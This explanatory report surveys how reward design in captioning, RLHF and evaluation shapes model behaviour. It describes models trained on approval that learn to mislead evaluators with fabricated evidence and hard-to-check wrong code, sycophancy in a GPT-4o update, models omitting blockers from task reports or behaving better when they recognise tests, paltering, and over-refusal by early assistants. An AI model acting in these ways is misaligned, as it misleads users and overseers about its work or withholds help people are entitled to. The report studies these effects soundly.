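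CIDEr penalizes invented objects less than people do. Rohrbach and colleagues had crowdworkers rate captions for 500 images on a scale of 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings rose modestly, from 0.282 to 0.322, when the researchers added a term for the share of mentioned objects that were actually in the image.

### Captions that all sound the same

CIDEr training also made captions more alike. People describe the same photograph in different ways, and Wang and Chan tested how well models reproduce this variety. They had each model write ten captions per image, used CIDEr to measure how similar the captions were to each other, and calculated a diversity score that is 0 if all ten are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Models trained on CIDEr had low diversity. In one example, the most accurate model by CIDEr repeated the same common phrases, while another model mentioned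 the trees and dry grass in the image.

Luo and Shakhnarovich conclude that training on CIDEr harms diversity in a way that sampling can't repair. A model can produce more varied text by sampling less likely words more often, and they tried this with several sampling methods and many settings. The CIDEr-trained model's captions became more varied, but at any given level of variety they were less accurate than those of the imitation-trained model.

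Diversity is a property of a set of captions, so scoring captions one at a time doesn't show when it falls. It matters for completeness when a user reads several captions of one picture, because ten versions of the same sentence describe no more of the picture than one does. The loss of diversity also helps to explain why, in the table of CLIP rewards, CIDEr training raised CIDEr by 14.6 points but made the captions no better at identifying their photographs.

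### When the reward comes from a judge model

Recent captioning models write a paragraph instead of a sentence, and developers can have a judge model compare that paragraph with the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests what happens when the judge gives a single overall score. The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that reads images and text, and trained it to imitate long captions written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 images, with Gemini scoring each caption against the image from 0 to 10. In one of two versions, Gemini also had a reference caption.

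The reward rose quickly and hallucinations fell, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. A separate benchmark shows which details the captions handled worse. Its F1 scores fall when a caption gets a detail wrong or leaves it out.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Overall score, with reference | Overall score, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
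| Kinds of object | 81.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Colour | 71.0 | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| Text in the image | 95.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| Average of nine categories | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.8 |

The largest loss in the table is in the number of objects, which is easy to get wrong or leave out. The models' descriptions contained less, but the models hadn't become worse at interpreting images. Their average scores on five tests that ask direct questions about images rose from 58.2 to 61.3 with a reference and to 60.1 without one.

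Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) produced a more extreme version of the same effect by using CHAIR itself as the reward in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. They trained InstructBLIP, an older open model, to raise precision (1 − CHAIRᵢ), the share of mentioned objects that are in the picture. They also measured recall, the share of the picture's objects that the caption mentions.

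| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIRᵢ | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 of precision and recall | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With CHAIR as the reward, captions became accurate but mentioned only about a fifth of the objects. When Nguyen and colleagues rewarded the F1 score instead, precision was almost as high and recall fell by only about one point. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference between 20.6% and 70.2% recall is far too large for the lack of repeated runs to matter much.

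The F1 reward didn't preserve everything, however. Captions became about a quarter shorter, going from an average of 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of invented or redundant content. But in one of their examples, the original caption mentions a skier weaving between orange flags, along with spectators and a chairlift that weren't there. The trained model's caption leaves out the spectators and the chairlift, but also the flags, which the researchers hadn't marked as invented. Flags aren't among COCO's 80 categories, so mentioning them couldn't increase the reward.

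Prompting without any training can cause a milder version of the same problem. Adding warnings against hallucination to the prompt reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 59.1% to 45.1%, but it also reduced recall from 71.3% to 63.1%.

### Why the newer rewards favour saying less

These newer rewards make captions less complete, whereas the older one made them less accurate. Much of the reversal comes from how confident a model must be that an object is in the image before mentioning it raises the expected reward. In the simplified version of CIDEr, 46% is enough. Precision sets a much higher threshold. If a caption names three objects and all of them are in the image, its precision is 1. Adding a fourth that is 90% likely to be there lowers the expected precision to 3.9 / 4 = 0.975. In general, adding an object helps only if it is more likely to be in the image than the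 average object already mentioned, so the safest caption names only one obvious object.

F1 also penalizes missing objects. If the picture contains five objects and the caption names three of them correctly, F1 is 0.75. A fourth object raises it to 0.889 if it is real and lowers it to 0.667 if it isn't, so mentioning it raises the expected score if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being real. This break-even point is always half of the current F1 score. Precision still reached 93.2% under this lenient rule because more than a quarter of the objects in the starting model's captions were invented, so training could remove many bad guesses before it had to give up any good ones.

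*ClaimDiff-RL* instructs its judge to consider coverage but to "penalize hallucination more than omission". If the judge penalizes a false claim twice as much as an omission, a model should mention a detail only if the detail is more than 67% likely to be true. The instructions don't give a ratio, so the real threshold depends on the judge.

Omissions are also harder to notice than false claims, because the judge has to work out what the caption should have included. When Gemini evaluated captions from one of the trained models with a human-written reference, it found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption. Without the reference it found 0.44, a drop of 45%, while the number of hallucinations it found dropped by 36%. Part of this difference may arise because the judge was instructed to ignore minor background details when it had no reference. But Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also agreed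 less about missing facts (a rank correlation of 0.33) than about hallucinations (0.54). A judge that overlooks omissions rewards short captions even if its instructions are balanced, which would explain why completeness fell further when the judge had no reference.

The length of captions probably contributes to the reversal too. Captions in 2018 averaged about nine words, so the older models had little to leave out. InstructBLIP hallucinated in 3.1% of cases when asked for a short caption, and in 60.9% when Nguyen and colleagues asked for a detailed description. A model that writes a paragraph can therefore avoid many errors by writing less. No experiment has trained the same model on CIDEr and on a judge's overall score to separate the effect of the reward from that of length.

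A reward can compare captions with human references without making them less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues added two measures of similarity to human captions, METEOR and BERTScore, to their F1 reward. The share of hallucinated objects barely changed, from 6.8% to 6.9%, while the captions came much closer to the human ones. The reward used in 2018, by contrast, didn't check the objects against the image.

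### Setting the balance

*ClaimDiff-RL* mainly proposes that the judge list specific errors before any score is calculated. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and gives every error a severity: 3 for a false claim, 2 for a missing or incomplete detail and 1 for a style problem. One version of the reward compares the model's weighted errors with those of the reference caption. With this reward, the average on the detail benchmark rose from 69.5 to 71.5, and the score for the number of objects rose from 44.1 to 49.8.

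The policy still trains on one number, but developers can now decide how much each kind of error counts. The researchers tried three sets of weights and counted errors on 160 images with human-written captions.

| Weights for style, missing details and false claims | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

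Moving from the first set to the second removed about two hallucinations for each extra missing fact, and moving from the second to the third removed fewer than two. The trade-off therefore became less favourable as the penalty for false claims grew.

With the middle set of weights, the model also avoided penalties by using vague phrases more often, such as "possibly" or "might be", which are hard to prove wrong. The researchers added a penalty for hedging beyond a small allowance, which cut the rate of such phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words.

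Most of these counts depend on Gemini, which both supplied the reward and did the evaluation, so the model may have learned to write captions that Gemini in particular rates highly. When three people checked about 300 of Gemini's decisions, they agreed with 87%. Human raters can score precision and recall directly, as they do under the THumB protocol for captions, and some developers of video captioning models have trained on a separate reward for each.

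Another approach penalizes omissions by testing how useful a caption is. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes an earlier method, CapRL, in which a language model that can't see the image answers questions about it from the caption alone. Leaving out a needed fact lowers the reward, but inventing a detail may not if no question depends on it.

The best balance between coverage and reliability depends on who reads the captions. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study of how visually impaired people respond to automatic captions of photographs. Some preferred captions that covered more, and others preferred more reliable ones. A sighted reader can see that there is no bench in the picture, but many of the people who most need a caption can't check it that way.

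## What happened to dialogue and question answering?

Raters can check a caption against the picture or a summary against the article. But a person who asks an assistant a question usually doesn't know the answer, so their approval depends partly on how convincing the reply sounds. Hosking and colleagues had already found that people miss more errors in confident answers, but they had told the models which tone to use, so their experiment couldn't show whether a model trained on approval would learn to be convincing without being right.

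### More approval, but no more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known right answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages (about 5,000 tokens on average). Each question had four possible answers, but Wen and colleagues kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

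Both starting models had 7 billion parameters and had learned to imitate example solutions. Reinforcement learning then trained them to raise one of these rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments. The people who supplied those judgments had no time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, the website whose later votes Fradkin and colleagues analyzed.
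- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a substitute for human judgment as the programming reward. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness correlated less with those verdicts, at 0.49.

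For the main experiment, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers to reading questions. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. They stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

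| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row is the false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

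The first two rows also show roughly where the extra approval went. Let W be the rise in approvals of wrong outputs and G the rise in approvals of correct ones, both as percentages of all outputs. Approving a wrong output adds an error, and approving a correct one removes an error. If correctness stays the same, then

change in approval = W + G

change in error rate = W − G

and W is half the sum of the two changes. For programming, W is about 14.4 and G is about zero, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reading reward, W is 8.4 and G is 1.0. With the task-specific reward, W is 10.8 and G is −4.8, which means that evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. These figures are approximate because correctness did change a little.

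### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, each argument supported the same answer throughout, and the reasoning errors were harder to spot. In an example about open-access journals, the trained model supported its choice with fabricated statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

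The programs became harder to check. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's could pass all three to five. These wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators struggled to follow the code and relied on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and evaluators could easily find its mistake.

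The programming result follows partly from the study's design. Wen and colleagues chose a reward based on easy tests like those their evaluators tend to write, so a model that learns to earn it will also pass the evaluators' tests. The general reward used for the reading task provides stronger evidence, because it came from ordinary users' votes on unrelated conversations.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for most evaluators rather than just for a gullible few, with increases for 71% of them under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three cases, though only just for programming (p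 = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

The time limit probably matters more. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, and nobody can read that and weigh an argument about it in three minutes. Evaluators had to search for the relevant lines or trust the model's quotations. People with an hour per question might have caught many of the errors, but most people who vote on chatbot answers don't spend that long either.

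The reading result is also harder to interpret because the policy may not have seen the passage. The paper's list of training data gives the policy's input as only the question and answer options, and the task-specific reward model's input also omits the passage. The list may be abbreviated, since Wen and colleagues say that some arguments quote fragments of the passage. Without the passage, the policy would have had little chance of becoming more accurate, but it could still have learned to write more convincing arguments.

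### Training on the true answers

Wen and colleagues also trained both models with correctness as the reward. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

In this control run, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. This shows that the training procedure could improve correctness, and that how misleading reinforcement learning makes answers depends on the reward. A developer who compared the models only by human approval would have preferred the ones that had learned to persuade.

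The reading model's reward did not depend on the quality of its argument, so its explanations stayed unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

Evaluators in these experiments judged only correctness, and they missed errors even though they had a financial reason to catch them. They weren't trading accuracy for warmth or length, as a person choosing between two chatbot answers might. This fits the "deceptive inflation" that Lang and colleagues derived for raters who see only part of what happened. It also shows a limit of disaggregated evaluation, because a separate accuracy score from these evaluators would have been just as misleading. Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between judged and actual correctness only because they had an answer key.

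Wen and colleagues also looked for the problem inside the model with a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used one to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' model, even after they tuned it. A detector that works on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss errors that became persuasive through ordinary training.

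### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Wen and colleagues' models were small, and no company released them. A year later, OpenAI released a model with a related fault to ChatGPT's users, the GPT-4o update that affirmed a user's claim to be a god. OpenAI called its behaviour sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reported that besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

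OpenAI trains on several reward signals with different weights, rather than a single overall rating. It considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record an overall rating of one answer but no reason for it. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

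A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The scores and weights are invented. If w is the weight on thumbs, the total is

(1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
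| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.700 |

The frank answer stays ahead until the weight passes about 0.43, when the flattering answer overtakes it. A test of a single change that raises the weight from 0 to 0.25 would therefore show that training still favours frankness, but a second increase of the same size, to 0.5, puts the flattering answer ahead.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. But thumbs feedback was one of the measures in the A/B tests and also part of the new reward, so a model that earned thumbs-ups by flattery would have done well on both.

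None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and research on related issues, such as emotional reliance, hadn't yet become part of the release process. OpenAI had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress and didn't normally let them block a release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

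The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The two accounts propose different kinds of remedy. In the first, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight, let users choose among personalities and have more users test models before release. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but people can stay satisfied with advice that is wrong. In the second, which goes further, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

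In the table above, frankness is one weighted part of a sum, so a high enough thumbs score can make up for any loss of it. If missing a minimum frankness score blocks a model's release, extra thumbs can't compensate. The minimum only helps if the test detects the fault, and OpenAI also promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously.

Neither account includes sycophancy scores from before and after the update, or an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs reward. The role of the thumbs reward is therefore OpenAI's own diagnosis, though a plausible one. The accounts are better evidence that OpenAI's evaluations had a gap, since the company had no reason to invent one.

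### Reactions, warmth and satisfaction

Meta tried a similar signal at about the same time. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), its researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, an emoji users can attach to a message. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, so the policy didn't train on a single overall rating either. In live tests, love reactions rose by 28%. The researchers also reported reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted, and said that the three objectives needed careful balancing. Love reactions don't measure accuracy, so the 28% gain can't show whether accuracy changed.

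Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher isolated warmth, one likely factor in such reactions, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They trained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic answers, and the models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models repeated more false claims, promoted more conspiracy theories and gave more bad medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

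The researchers in that experiment used supervised training on warmer versions of ordinary answers, with no reward, so the loss of accuracy can't be a case of a policy exploiting an overall rating. It suggests that warmth and accuracy are linked inside these models, and that raising one can lower the other even when nobody rewards errors. Models trained to sound cold didn't show the same loss, so extra training alone probably didn't cause it.

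The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer who scored accuracy separately but used only those benchmarks would have missed the fall in accuracy. It happened when users were upset or had already stated a wrong answer, and benchmark questions don't usually include those situations.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues used RLHF to train an assistant that advised simulated customers about products. The reward was a single overall rating of the customer's immediate satisfaction. Satisfaction rose by 48%, but truthfulness fell sharply, most of all when the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted. In these cases, it claimed that the product had the feature about a fifth of the time before training and more than four-fifths of the time afterwards.

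The paper takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues compared the model's internal estimate that a statement is true with whether the model asserts it:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and assertion|

An index near 0 means that the model's assertions depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated. The formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so a model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score 0. The index therefore separates indifference to the truth from systematic lying, which a count of false statements can't do. It rose after RLHF, which suggests that training changed what the assistant would say and that its false claims weren't simply mistakes about the products.

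Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a commitment), unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, for instance by praising an investment's past returns without mentioning its risks. Checking each sentence for factual errors would miss the problem, which is that the answer leaves out the fact that matters most to the customer.

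The customers were simulated and the trained models were small, so the effects may differ in size in commercial assistants. The reward also came immediately after each conversation, before a customer could discover that the product lacked the feature. A rating collected after the customer had used the product would have penalized many of the false claims.

### Fewer improper actions, more missing obstacles

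By late 2026, assistants often carried out long tasks and then reported the results, so being candid about unfinished work mattered more. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

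Suppose an agent has to add up sales from four regional files and finds only three. If it reports the total for three regions as the company's total, it has made a false claim. If it reports "sales in the available files" without mentioning that one is missing, the statement is true, but the reader may still think the figure covers the whole company. Either way, someone who sees only the final message will have trouble spotting the problem, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators had trouble spotting persuasive wrong answers.

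OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, devotes a page to this fault under the heading "Blocker Deception". In the document's overview, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles. An average over those evaluations could have hidden the change.

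The improvement in workplace conduct may not fully carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time for reasons like this, and reads similar scores as a sign that safety is losing ground.

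OpenAI's results don't show that a single reward caused the omissions, because they compare finished models, which can differ in their data, their training and the tasks they learned from. Training on approval may have contributed, since a rater who reads only the final message might prefer one that describes a finished job to one that admits a problem. Showing that a reward was responsible would take a comparison like Wen and colleagues' control run, with the same starting model trained on different rewards.

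OpenAI did find a partial remedy that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

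## Does training on one rating make models less cautious or too cautious?

Caution can go wrong in opposite directions. An assistant that helps to plan a bank robbery isn't cautious enough, and one that won't explain how to "kill" a Python program is too cautious. A single caution score could hide a loss on one side behind a gain on the other, just as an overall rating can. Researchers therefore measure four things:

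- Refusing harmful requests: how often the model turns down a request that would cause harm.
- Answering harmless requests: how often the model helps with a safe request, even if it sounds dangerous. Researchers call a failure here over-refusal.
- Declining when ignorant: how often the model answers "I don't know" when it has no good answer.
- Matching confidence to results: whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

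### One score for helpful and harmless answers

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of human choices for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets, each with 42,000 comparisons.

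Reward models trained only on the helpfulness choices did far worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50%, but the helpfulness models ranked most of the pairs backwards. This happened because the more helpful reply can also be the more harmful one, as when someone asks for help robbing a bank.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, and the larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

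They suggest that a mixed reward model may in effect work out what kind of request it has and then score the answer accordingly. If so, a small calculation shows how one score can push a policy either way. Suppose that refusing a harmful request earns h points more than complying, and that complying with a harmless request earns g points more than refusing. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, as far as the reward model can tell, refusing earns more on average when

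p × h > (1 − p) × g, which is the same as p > g / (g + h)

If g and h are equal, the threshold for refusing is a 50% chance of harm. If h is four times g, the threshold is 20%, so training favours refusing a request that is 75% likely to be harmless. If g is four times h, the threshold is 80%, so training favours helping with a request that is 75% likely to be harmful. Changing the weights reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A model that recognizes harmful requests more reliably makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, which may be why the larger models lost less.

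Bai and colleagues' early policies were too cautious. Many of them recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on harmlessness and is easy to learn, while helping people takes a different skill for every task.

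The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer, the comparisons taught the policy what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. Policies trained only for helpfulness had the opposite problem, since people could provoke them into harmful answers far more easily.

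RLHF can make models better at refusing harmful requests, but only if enough of the data penalizes harm. Ordinary chat ratings are a poor source of such data because raters penalize refusals heavily.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Recent models seldom fail the older tests of over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, with little room left for improvement. This result is stronger evidence about the kinds of prompt in those sets than about new kinds of request, because the sets have been public for years and developers can train on their prompts or similar ones.

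Tests that use harmful requests have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety document for that model, the company's earlier tests of disallowed content had become relatively saturated, so it built harder ones from cases its models did not yet handle ideally. The main metric for the new tests measures only whether the output is unsafe. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, just as a caption can avoid errors by leaving things out. The result therefore needs to be read alongside a test of harmless requests.

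The wording of refusals has changed too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, which is closer to what Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022.

Researchers are still training models against over-refusal, however. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of a general helpfulness score and a judge model's score for not refusing. The judge's instructions include a scale from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a reply that lectures the user or blocks even safe related requests). A partial answer that leaves out key details gets a 2, so the scale can also measure caution that would not show up in a count of outright refusals.

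The evidence on harmless requests therefore suggests that early RLHF models were too cautious and that models have improved a lot since, at least on familiar prompts.

### Why guessing pays

Admitting ignorance is a different kind of caution, and a reward model can score it too low even when it ranks most other answers correctly. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs of answers written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it scored the better answer higher in 86% of them. It was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance.

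In one of these pairs, the question was how American presidential elections work. The better answer apologized and suggested searching the web. The worse one described the Electoral College in detail but gave the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. Researchers had written both answers, while the reward model had learned only from model-written text, so it may do better on typical model outputs.

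Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing can raise a model's score even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

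Their remedy is to subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering gains points on average only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 90% likely to be right therefore gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points by answering. At 75% it gains nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6. Setting t to 0 gives the ordinary scoring rule.

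OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article, gives results for two of the company's models that show how much the rule matters. The test is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows show scores for the same answers under different penalties.

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
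| Score with no penalty | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put the other model ahead.

This comparison is a little unfair to both models, since neither was told about a penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore put the scoring rule in the question in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. The four declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored below zero, less than they would have earned by answering "I don't know" to every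 question.

Kalai and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the same method raised the score of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, declining makes no sense, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

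### What happens when only right answers earn a reward

The argument about guessing identifies an incentive but doesn't by itself show that training responds to it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports an experiment on this. The researchers trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. Each prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

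They then tested the models on problems with no solution. In one, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the question is which number was erased. The original problem has an answer because the numbers start at 1, but the altered version leaves that out. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

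Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training, and ended at or near zero. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax".

To counter it, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares the models after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

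| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the four models learned to decline to answer, but lost some accuracy. The competition test has only 40 problems, so a drop of eight points is about three problems, but all four models' scores fell.

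This reward can be expected to make a model give up on some hard problems that do have solutions, because declining gets a higher reward on average when the chance that a problem has no solution is greater than the chance of solving it. This happens more often when the training data contains more unanswerable problems. When half of the data was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. The training data also contained mistakes. A language model had altered the problems, and two of the researchers judged only 87% of the alterations in a sample to be correct.

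Qwen2.5-7B also began to decline questions outside mathematics. It declined 94% of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens live, up from 1%. But all five tests with answerable questions covered mathematics or physics, so the experiment can't show whether the model also began to decline ordinary factual questions.

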